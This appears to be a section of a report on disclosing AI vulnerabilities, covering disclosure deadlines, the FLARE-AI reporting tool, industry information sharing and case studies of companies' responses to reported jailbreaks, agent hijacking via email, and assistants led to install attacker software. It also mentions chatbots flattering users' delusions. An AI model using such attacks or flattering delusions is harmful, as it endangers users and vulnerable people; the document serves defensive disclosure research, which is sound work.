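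For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to mental health problems, Transluce decides case by case. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. The man whose brother received flattering answers about coded television messages found a flaw of this kind. Publishing it would help other families choose a safer product and would hardly help criminals, so there is little reason to wait.

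The policy has exceptions. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers, particularly if the model is downloadable and nobody can patch every copy. It may also withhold some attack prompts to check a fix later. It may give no advance notice to a company that lacks a disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a history of retaliating against researchers. If Transluce has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model, that agreement may override the 60 days.

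Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce says that under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy. The 60-day limit appears to be Transluce's own choice, so another evaluator could presumably meet the requirement with a different deadline.

AI companies also report flaws in other people's software, and they give themselves more freedom than they give participants in their closed bounties. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict deadline, and the company usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. But it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or act diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. It may also alert bodies such as CISA. OpenAI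 generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets target deadlines for flaws the company reports from January 2027, though Anthropic may deviate from them. For flaws it reports before then, the deadline is 90 days.

| Policy | Normal deadline for publishing | If the company is working on a fix | If nobody replies |
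|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 60 days | Longer by agreement | 60 days |
| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
| OpenAI, flaws in others' software | None | Usually waits for consent | May publish or tell the authorities |
| Anthropic, flaws in others' software, from 2027 | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45, or on release of a patch if sooner | Possibly 14 more days, on request | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publish at the deadline |

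Anthropic will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Its target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a possible seven-day extension.

Jailbreaks may need longer deadlines than software flaws, because a company can't simply patch them. In the invented case from the first section, the company needed 52 days to find a mitigation that held. Under Anthropic's target for high-severity software flaws, the researcher would have published on day 30, or day 44 with an extension. Transluce's deadline would have given the company just enough time. This supports a longer embargo for jailbreaks but doesn't justify an indefinite one, especially for a summary that omits the method.

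### FLARE-AI

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill out a different form for each of them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, studied this problem and built an open-source tool to address it. They compared 12 prominent reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and public databases of AI incidents. They identified five recurring problems:

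1. Reporting channels are hard to find. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew about the coordinators.
2. It's often unclear which flaws a system accepts, and different systems classify the same flaw differently.
3. The forms ask for different information. One has 7 fields and another has 53. Developers need to know the exact model version and how the reporter reached it, but most forms record only the model's name.
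4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. The team found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors.
5. Few systems explain what to do with evidence that may be illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, whether real or AI-generated.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first. The comparison covers forms and policies, not how well anyone handles the reports. The team also chose which systems to compare and then built a tool based on the problems it found. Readers can still easily check most of the findings by opening the forms.

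Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked at AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those relevant to the case.

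On the form, the reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, it produces a standard report that the recipients' software can also read. The reporter can download the report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, then choose which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it.

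Reports sent to CERT/CC arrive in VINCE, the platform it uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists then review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a notice. A single report can therefore reach several developers either directly from FLARE-AI or through CERT/CC.

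Much of this wasn't running when the tool came out. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it on 1 July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Choosing any other recipient only added its name to a list. The researchers were still working on full delivery, so a reporter should download her report, send it to each company herself and ask CERT/CC to confirm that it has arrived.

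Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave that for future research. They also warn that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, although not storing reports centrally reduces this risk. If a reporter sends an unfixed jailbreak to a dozen organisations, any of them could leak it. She should first tell a coordinator and the developers whose models she has tested, and wait until the embargo ends before submitting it to public databases.

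### Sharing between companies, and a proposed clearinghouse

Large AI companies also have a private way to warn each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and lists jailbreaks among its examples. All of the Forum's members signed it. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

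The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members of the industry group have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that developers rarely share reports, but the exchange is confidential, so they might not have seen it. The update doesn't indicate how many jailbreaks members have shared, how quickly, or whether any came from outside researchers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* states that sharing is voluntary, so a researcher can ask a member company to pass on her report but can't assume that it will.

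Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give this job to an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports on a common scale. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund that the companies supported, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel propose is similar but would cover a wider range of flaws. It would also notify businesses that supply training data, host models or build apps on them.

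The repair times would be especially valuable because outsiders can't currently compare companies on them. But a slow company would want its repair times published least of all, and nobody could force it to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to help design the grading scale and pay the rewards, so the clearinghouse would depend on the firms whose delays it published. Public funding would avoid that but make the clearinghouse dependent on a government, and the Fable 5 case shows that governments have their own disputes with AI companies.

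FLARE-AI and CERT/CC currently come closest to such a body. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that they could also send reports to the federal clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June. They can pass on warnings, but they don't pay researchers, and companies can ignore them.

### One jailbreak at four companies

Suppose the researcher finds a jailbreak that gets models from companies A, B, C and D to help with most kinds of cyberattack. Company A would pay for it through a closed bounty. Before signing anything, she asks A for written permission to tell the other three companies. A refuses, so she gives up the reward and reports the jailbreak through A's public mailbox.

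She writes the report once in FLARE-AI, downloads it and adapts a copy for each company.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | She reports to all four companies and says she plans to publish a summary, without prompts, on day 60 |
| 3 | A, B and C acknowledge the report; D sends only an automatic reply |
| 8 | She tries D's security contact and asks its press office, without giving details, who handles safety reports |
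| 15 | She sends the case to CERT/CC, which also tries to reach D |
| 24 | B blocks the jailbreak, and the fix passes her retest |
| 41 | A does the same |
| 55 | C's fix fails her retest, and C asks for 14 more days |
| 74 | C's second fix works; D's model is still vulnerable and D still hasn't replied |

Because all four companies have the same weakness, the length of the embargo depends largely on the slowest company making an honest effort to fix it. If B described the jailbreak publicly on day 24, attackers could use it against A, C and D. Each report should mention that other developers have the same weakness and ask the company not to publish before the agreed date. C deserves its extra 14 days because it has shown her a fix in progress. CERT/CC's usual 45-day wait would end on day 60, so she also has to ask CERT/CC to wait longer.

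D's silence shouldn't delay publication any further, or a company could avoid bad publicity by never answering. But publishing the prompts would hurt D's users and the victims of any attack more than it would hurt D. On day 74 she should publish the summary with the dates for all four companies, state that D never replied, and keep the method private for as long as it works on D's model. OpenAI's policy on other companies' software would allow going public about a vendor that behaved like D, and so would Transluce's policy.

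Naming D tells attackers which model to try. For a cyber jailbreak this is probably acceptable if the summary doesn't hint at the method, because D's customers need the warning to protect themselves or change supplier. Naming D would be harder to justify if the jailbreak produced working instructions for a biological weapon. In that case she should give D's name and the full details to a government body that can contact the company, and leave both out of the public summary until D has blocked the jailbreak. If D's model is downloadable, some copies will stay vulnerable forever, so she may never be able to publish the method safely.

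## How often companies respond to outside findings

Nobody knows what share of reported AI vulnerabilities companies answer or fix, because companies don't publish comparable figures. The best evidence comes from a handful of cases in which researchers told several companies about the same flaw and recorded what happened. In one case, only one of nine companies replied. In another, ten of eleven replied, but none of the ten announced a fix before the researchers published.

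### What happened when researchers told several companies

Before ChatGPT, Boucher and colleagues found a flaw in several commercial language systems and told the providers. They received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time, according to *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, the study of 264 vendors' policies.

Reports about chatbots met a similar response in 2025. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) say they told several leading AI companies about a universal jailbreak, both through bug bounties and directly. Several companies never replied. Others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested another channel. The team called the responses "often inadequate", but readers can't check that judgement because the paper doesn't name the companies or say how many there were.

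The team's evidence on fixes is stronger. The team began with a jailbreak that somebody had posted online more than seven months earlier. Companies could have learned about it without a private report, but many of the leading models were still vulnerable.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a jailbreak that researchers tested on 25 models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The researchers alerted all nine companies before publishing. Only Anthropic responded, saying it was reviewing the findings, according to one of the researchers, cited in eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*.

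In June 2025 a team that included Microsoft researchers told 28 AI providers about a privacy flaw that let someone monitoring a customer's internet connection guess the topic of an encrypted chat. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that four providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had made changes by November, while others declined or never answered. On a model that Microsoft hosts, one mitigation lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would be perfect. The team judged that the attack probably no longer posed a practical risk there, although the drop looks small. Some of the researchers were assessing their own employer's fix.

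*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), which has the largest count of company responses, found that attackers could hijack AI agents that handle people's email. The researchers contacted 67 vendors. All four makers of frameworks for building such agents acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished apps did. The disclosures led to 16 CVE identifiers, yet the vulnerabilities were still open when the paper appeared.

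Researchers got a better response when they disclosed a flaw in the services that let customers train their own version of a model. According to *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), they told OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and paid them a bounty on 21 February. Anthropic also confirmed that it understood the flaw, and both companies gave permission to publish. Neither company's statement mentions a fix.

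Two disclosures from 2026 were unfinished when the researchers wrote about them. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) describes its disclosure process as "ongoing". Its researchers had sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) concerns systems that let AI agents make payments. Its researchers told CoralOS, Fetch.ai and Google on 6 July, with a 90-day embargo. Google's bounty programme for open-source software declined the reports because of the project's tier, and CoralOS and Fetch.ai hadn't replied when the preprint came out.

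The table also includes *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), which reported to eleven companies and projects that AI assistants could be led to install an attacker's software.

| Source | When | Told | Replied | Fixes known at publication | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boucher and colleagues | Before ChatGPT | Several | Few | Most made none | Unknown |
| *No, of Course I Can!* | January 2025 | 2 | 2 | None mentioned in the companies' statements | None mentioned |
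| Fire and colleagues | By May 2025 | Several | Some | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| *Whisper Leak* | June 2025 | 28 | No count | 4 | Yes, on one Microsoft-hosted model |
| *Your Mailbox Is Mine* | 2025 | 67 | 22 | 0 | Nothing to retest |
| eWeek, on the nine-company jailbreak | By November 2025 | 9 | 1 | None reported | Nothing to retest |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | January 2026 | 4 | No count | None reported | Nothing to retest |
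| *Beware of Agentic Botnets* | Replies from February to May 2026 | 11 | 10 | None announced | Nothing to retest |
| *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* | July 2026 | 3 | 1 | None reported | Nothing to retest |

Five of these cases give both how many companies were told and how many replied. In total, 36 of 92 companies replied, or 39%, but that average is close to meaningless. The email study accounts for 67 of the 92, and without it the rate is 14 out of 25, or 56%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also appear several times each, and the flaws range from jailbreaks to ordinary security holes.

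### Ten replies and no announced fix

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* is the most informative of these studies because it prints the replies, so readers can judge the companies' reasons for themselves.

| Answer | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Would assess the report or consider changes | Google, Cline, ClawHub, xAI's safety team |
| Out of scope, or not a vulnerability | GitHub, Cursor, OpenAI, OpenClaw, Anthropic, NanoClaw |
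| No reply by publication | ZeroClaw |

Most of the refusals are defensible individually. The flaw involves a model that makes a mistake, an assistant that acts on it and a platform that hosts the attacker's files, and these often belong to three organisations. GitHub, which hosts software, replied that the risk came from models and the tools that use them. Anthropic pointed out that the assistants in the study were other companies' products. OpenClaw, which makes one of those assistants, said its security policy doesn't cover harm from add-ons that a trusted user has chosen to install. Each applied its own rules, so nobody took responsibility for the whole problem.

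ClawHub, which distributes add-ons for AI assistants, came closest to accepting part of it. The company agreed that the models' mistakes were a risk and listed several changes it was considering, but argued that its security checks would block malicious uploads. The researchers hadn't tested those checks because they had deliberately uploaded only harmless files, but they cite other work showing that attackers can get past such checks.

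Anthropic and xAI both referred the researchers to separate mailboxes for model flaws. Anthropic closed the report and directed them to "modelbugbounty", the address its bounty policy gives for jailbreaks. They wrote to it and had no answer by the time they published. xAI's bounty team praised the research, ruled it out of scope and recommended the company's "safety" mailbox. xAI replied from that mailbox on 19 May that reports about jailbreaks and similar flaws were "being processed for our evaluation". The reply also covered where to send security flaws and child safety concerns, so it was probably a standard text. In a simple count of replies, it has the same weight as ClawHub's detailed answer.

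### The same companies, different answers

None of the three most frequently contacted companies was consistently responsive or unresponsive.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in services for training custom models, January 2025 | Paid a bounty | Confirmed that it understood the flaw | Not part of the disclosure |
| Jailbreak of nine companies' models, by November 2025 | No reply | Said it was reviewing the findings | No reply |
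| Assistants that install an attacker's software, 2026 | Called it out of scope | Closed the report as informative | Filed a bug with a product team |
| Flaws in payment systems for AI agents, July 2026 | Not part of the disclosure | Not part of the disclosure | Declined the reports |

OpenAI paid for a report of a flaw in a particular service but didn't reply to one about a jailbreak, which fits a bounty policy that excludes jailbreaks. Google passed one report to a product team and turned down another that went to a different programme. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the type of flaw and the reporting channel matter at least as much as the company. Researchers will therefore learn more from how a company treated similar findings than from any overall response rate.

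### Fixes, payments and silence in single cases

Companies can cooperate closely with outside researchers when they want to. Before publishing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), researchers worked with the makers of all the affected products to put mitigations in place, and sent advance copies to other companies that might have the same flaw. But the attack threatened the companies' own intellectual property, which gave them an unusually strong reason to fix it. Bounty policies also favor reports of this kind of threat. Companies nearly always accept reports about copying a model and usually reject jailbreaks.

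OpenAI also mitigated a jailbreak reported through a coordinator. Dave Kuszmar reported a way past ChatGPT's safeguards to CERT/CC, which notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. In CERT/CC's public notice, Christopher Cullen writes that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability. CERT/CC last updated OpenAI's entry on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notification, which matches the centre's usual deadline for publishing. In its statement in the notice, OpenAI thanks the reporter and says it is constantly making its models more robust, but it doesn't explain what changed. The notice still lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown", so a search of only the status field would miss the fix.

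A company could respond well to every report it received and still sell a model that people can jailbreak, because fixing one jailbreak doesn't prevent others. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described two more, which affected several AI services.

Sometimes a reporter gets paid only after a dispute. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes a ChatGPT leak similar to the one in the first section, where a customer found another person's conversations. In his case the leak appeared to include personal and health information. He says that the first assessment of his report failed and that the platform later reopened it. He also says such reports are hard for staff to assess, because a chatbot can invent a convincing medical record and someone has to establish whether a real person's data has leaked. Bugcrowd, which runs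 OpenAI's bounty, now gives the report its top priority rating, lists a $2,000 reward and marks the flaw as accepted and fixed. Uzonyi is the only source for the dispute, but anyone can check the outcome on Bugcrowd's page.

Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety mailbox in October 2025 and, by his account, received only an automated response. He and Gleave describe this in an article that doesn't include xAI's side.

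Seven months later, xAI told the botnet researchers from the same mailbox that it would contact reporters only "if further information is needed". If xAI already worked this way in October, its staff may have read Barton-Cooper's report and acted on it without telling him. They may also have ignored it, and his account doesn't show which. xAI could settle this by saying what it did with the report and when.

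### What open-source AI projects show

Responses are easier to track in open-source projects, because anyone can see whether the code has changed. For *Poster*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 reports from huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source software. Among AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% of vulnerabilities in other software.

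The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The reports on other software date from September 2021 to September 2023, and the AI reports from September 2023 to February 2025, so the other software projects had much longer to make repairs. The platform also got a new owner in mid-2023 and began to specialise in AI, so it may have handled reports differently in the two periods. A fix rate of 99.7% is so high that older reports may mostly have become public only after a fix. Ayala and Garcia describe their results as preliminary.

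Even so, half is a large share to leave unfixed, particularly as 72% of the AI vulnerabilities were rated high or critical. Slow review can't explain all of them, since reviews took 86 days on average, close to the 90 days that Ayala and Garcia consider normal for companies. Ayala and Garcia suggest that the repairs are complex. But many of the flaws were familiar, such as letting an attacker read files outside the permitted folder (11.3%) or failing to control access properly (7.6%). Engineers can fix these in the code, so the argument that jailbreaks can't be patched doesn't apply to them.

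Users may keep running these projects without hearing about the flaws, because 44.4% of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers were missing from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which many warning systems rely on.

The 49.5% figure doesn't apply to hosted models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies can update these models for everyone at once, but can't always fix them by changing code. The table compares open-source projects, hosted models, and downloadable models.

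| | Open-source project | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the fix | Maintainers, often volunteers | The company's staff | The developer, for new copies only |
| What users must do | Install the update | Nothing | Replace their copy |
| Can outsiders see the change? | Yes, in the code | Only by testing, unless the company announces it | They can compare versions |

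For ordinary software, according to *SoK* (2026), the number of public CVE records more than doubled in 2026 and a growing share were rated high or critical, but the time from report to fix didn't change noticeably. Hosted models have no comparable public record, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are getting faster or slower at fixing jailbreaks.

### Three fix rates from ten reports

Anyone who wants to compare companies also has to decide which reports to count. Take ten invented reports from a university team, each about a different jailbreak:

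- All ten get an automatic message.
- The team hears nothing more about two of them.
- Staff reject three as out of scope.
- The companies accept five as valid vulnerabilities and mitigate three of those.

| Reports counted | Calculation | Share mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the team sent | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Reports that a person answered | 3 ÷ 8 | 37.5% |
| Reports that the companies accepted | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |

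All three rates are correct. The team would probably quote the first, and the companies the last. The last is the easiest to manipulate, because it depends on which jailbreaks the companies accept. If they had rejected the two jailbreaks they accepted but didn't mitigate, their rate would have risen from 60% to 100% without any additional mitigation.

A rate based on all reports can be unfair to companies, since some reports are wrong or repeat earlier ones. About one in six reports to Google's AI bounty led to a mitigation. That figure seems to count all reports, so it isn't comparable to a higher rate based only on accepted reports.

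People can also disagree about what counts as a success. In the example, the companies responded to all ten reports if automatic messages count, and to eight (80%) if they don't. If the team retests the three mitigations and only two hold, the share of reports that led to a working mitigation falls to 20%.

In the botnet study, ten of the eleven companies and projects (91%) replied. Four (36%) left open the possibility of a change, but none announced one. A headline could accurately report the same disclosure as a 91% response rate or a 0% fix rate.

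The count also depends on when it is taken. If the three mitigations in the invented example arrive on days 20, 45 and 100, a paper published on day 60 will report two. Several studies in the first table have this problem because the researchers published while companies were still handling the reports. Whisper Leak allowed about five months, which is a fairer test of whether a company will eventually act.

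A company that wanted outsiders to trust its response rate could publish how many reports it had received, answered, accepted, mitigated and retested by a stated cut-off date. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they needed.

### Why the published record may mislead

People who report vulnerabilities know whether the company replied, so the counts of replies are fairly reliable for the cases they cover. The counts of fixes are less reliable because a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

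*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two changes that made a jailbreak less useful but would not appear in a count of announced fixes. The researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak and recommended making a particular setting compulsory. An Anthropic researcher assured them that the responsible teams had received the report. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model to enforce that setting. The researchers would like to believe that their report played a part, but note that the industry was already moving in that direction. They also noticed that one of Google's models had begun to give shorter and less detailed harmful answers.

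Confidential reports are missing as well. Companies bar participants in closed bounties from describing what they found, and the study of 264 vendors identified ten with private programmes whose scope outsiders can't see. Invited testers may get quicker replies than strangers, so leaving out their reports could make companies look less responsive than they are. But leaving them out also hides slow repairs, and without the records nobody can say which effect is larger.

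People whose reports go unanswered have more reason to write about them publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that dissatisfied researchers may publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix, and cite someone who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Public accounts can therefore make companies seem less responsive than they are. If a company answers 80 of 100 reports, and 10% of the people who got an answer write about it but 50% of those who didn't do, there will be 8 public accounts of answered reports and 10 of unanswered ones. The response rate calculated from those accounts would be 44% instead of 80%.

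This bias affects academic studies less than single complaints such as Barton-Cooper's, because researchers who need publications usually write up their work however companies treat them. A single complaint can show that a company failed to answer a serious report, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

Some published jailbreaks were never reported to the companies. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which received advance notice. The paper's stated reason is that the general approach was already widely known, so there was no new vulnerability to report. Counting these jailbreaks as ignored reports would be unfair to the companies. Not notifying them is still questionable, because Fire and colleagues found that a widely known jailbreak can keep working for months.

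Most people in these studies were experienced researchers, and some had contacts that ordinary users lack. After OpenAI's bounty program ruled their report out of scope, the botnet researchers could still show their findings to security engineers at the company, which a parent with a worrying transcript probably couldn't do. The published response rates may therefore be too high for the general public, even if ignored reporters and silent fixes make them too low for other researchers.

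### How repeat tests could measure behavioural flaws

Most of the cases above concern attacks, so we can learn little from them about how companies respond to reports of behavioural flaws, such as the chatbot flattering a user's delusion in the first section. For these flaws, whether the chatbot behaves better afterwards matters more than whether the company replies.

A consumer or child-safety group could measure this by running the same test before telling the company and again some months later. Suppose a tester pretends to have delusions in 100 conversations with a chatbot, and the chatbot encourages them in 40. The group reports this to the company and repeats the test three months later, and the chatbot encourages them in 20. The behaviour has clearly improved, but the report may not be the reason, because companies often update their models.

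Testing a second company's chatbot would help separate the effect of the report from that of ordinary updates. If that company hadn't heard about the findings, and its result went from 38 to 30, then ordinary updates might account for about 8 points of the first company's 20-point improvement, and the report could account for the other 12. But with only 100 conversations in each test, a 12-point difference could easily be chance. The group would need at least two or three hundred per test to have much confidence in it.

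This design has an ethical problem, since the second company's users stay exposed while the group waits. For a flaw that could contribute to a suicide, the group should tell both companies immediately and accept weaker evidence about what caused any improvement.

The group should also withhold some of the test conversations from the company. A company that receives all of them can train its chatbot to handle those examples and do little about the general problem. If the chatbot improves only on the conversations the company has seen, the fix is too narrow, like a patch that blocks only the original jailbreak.
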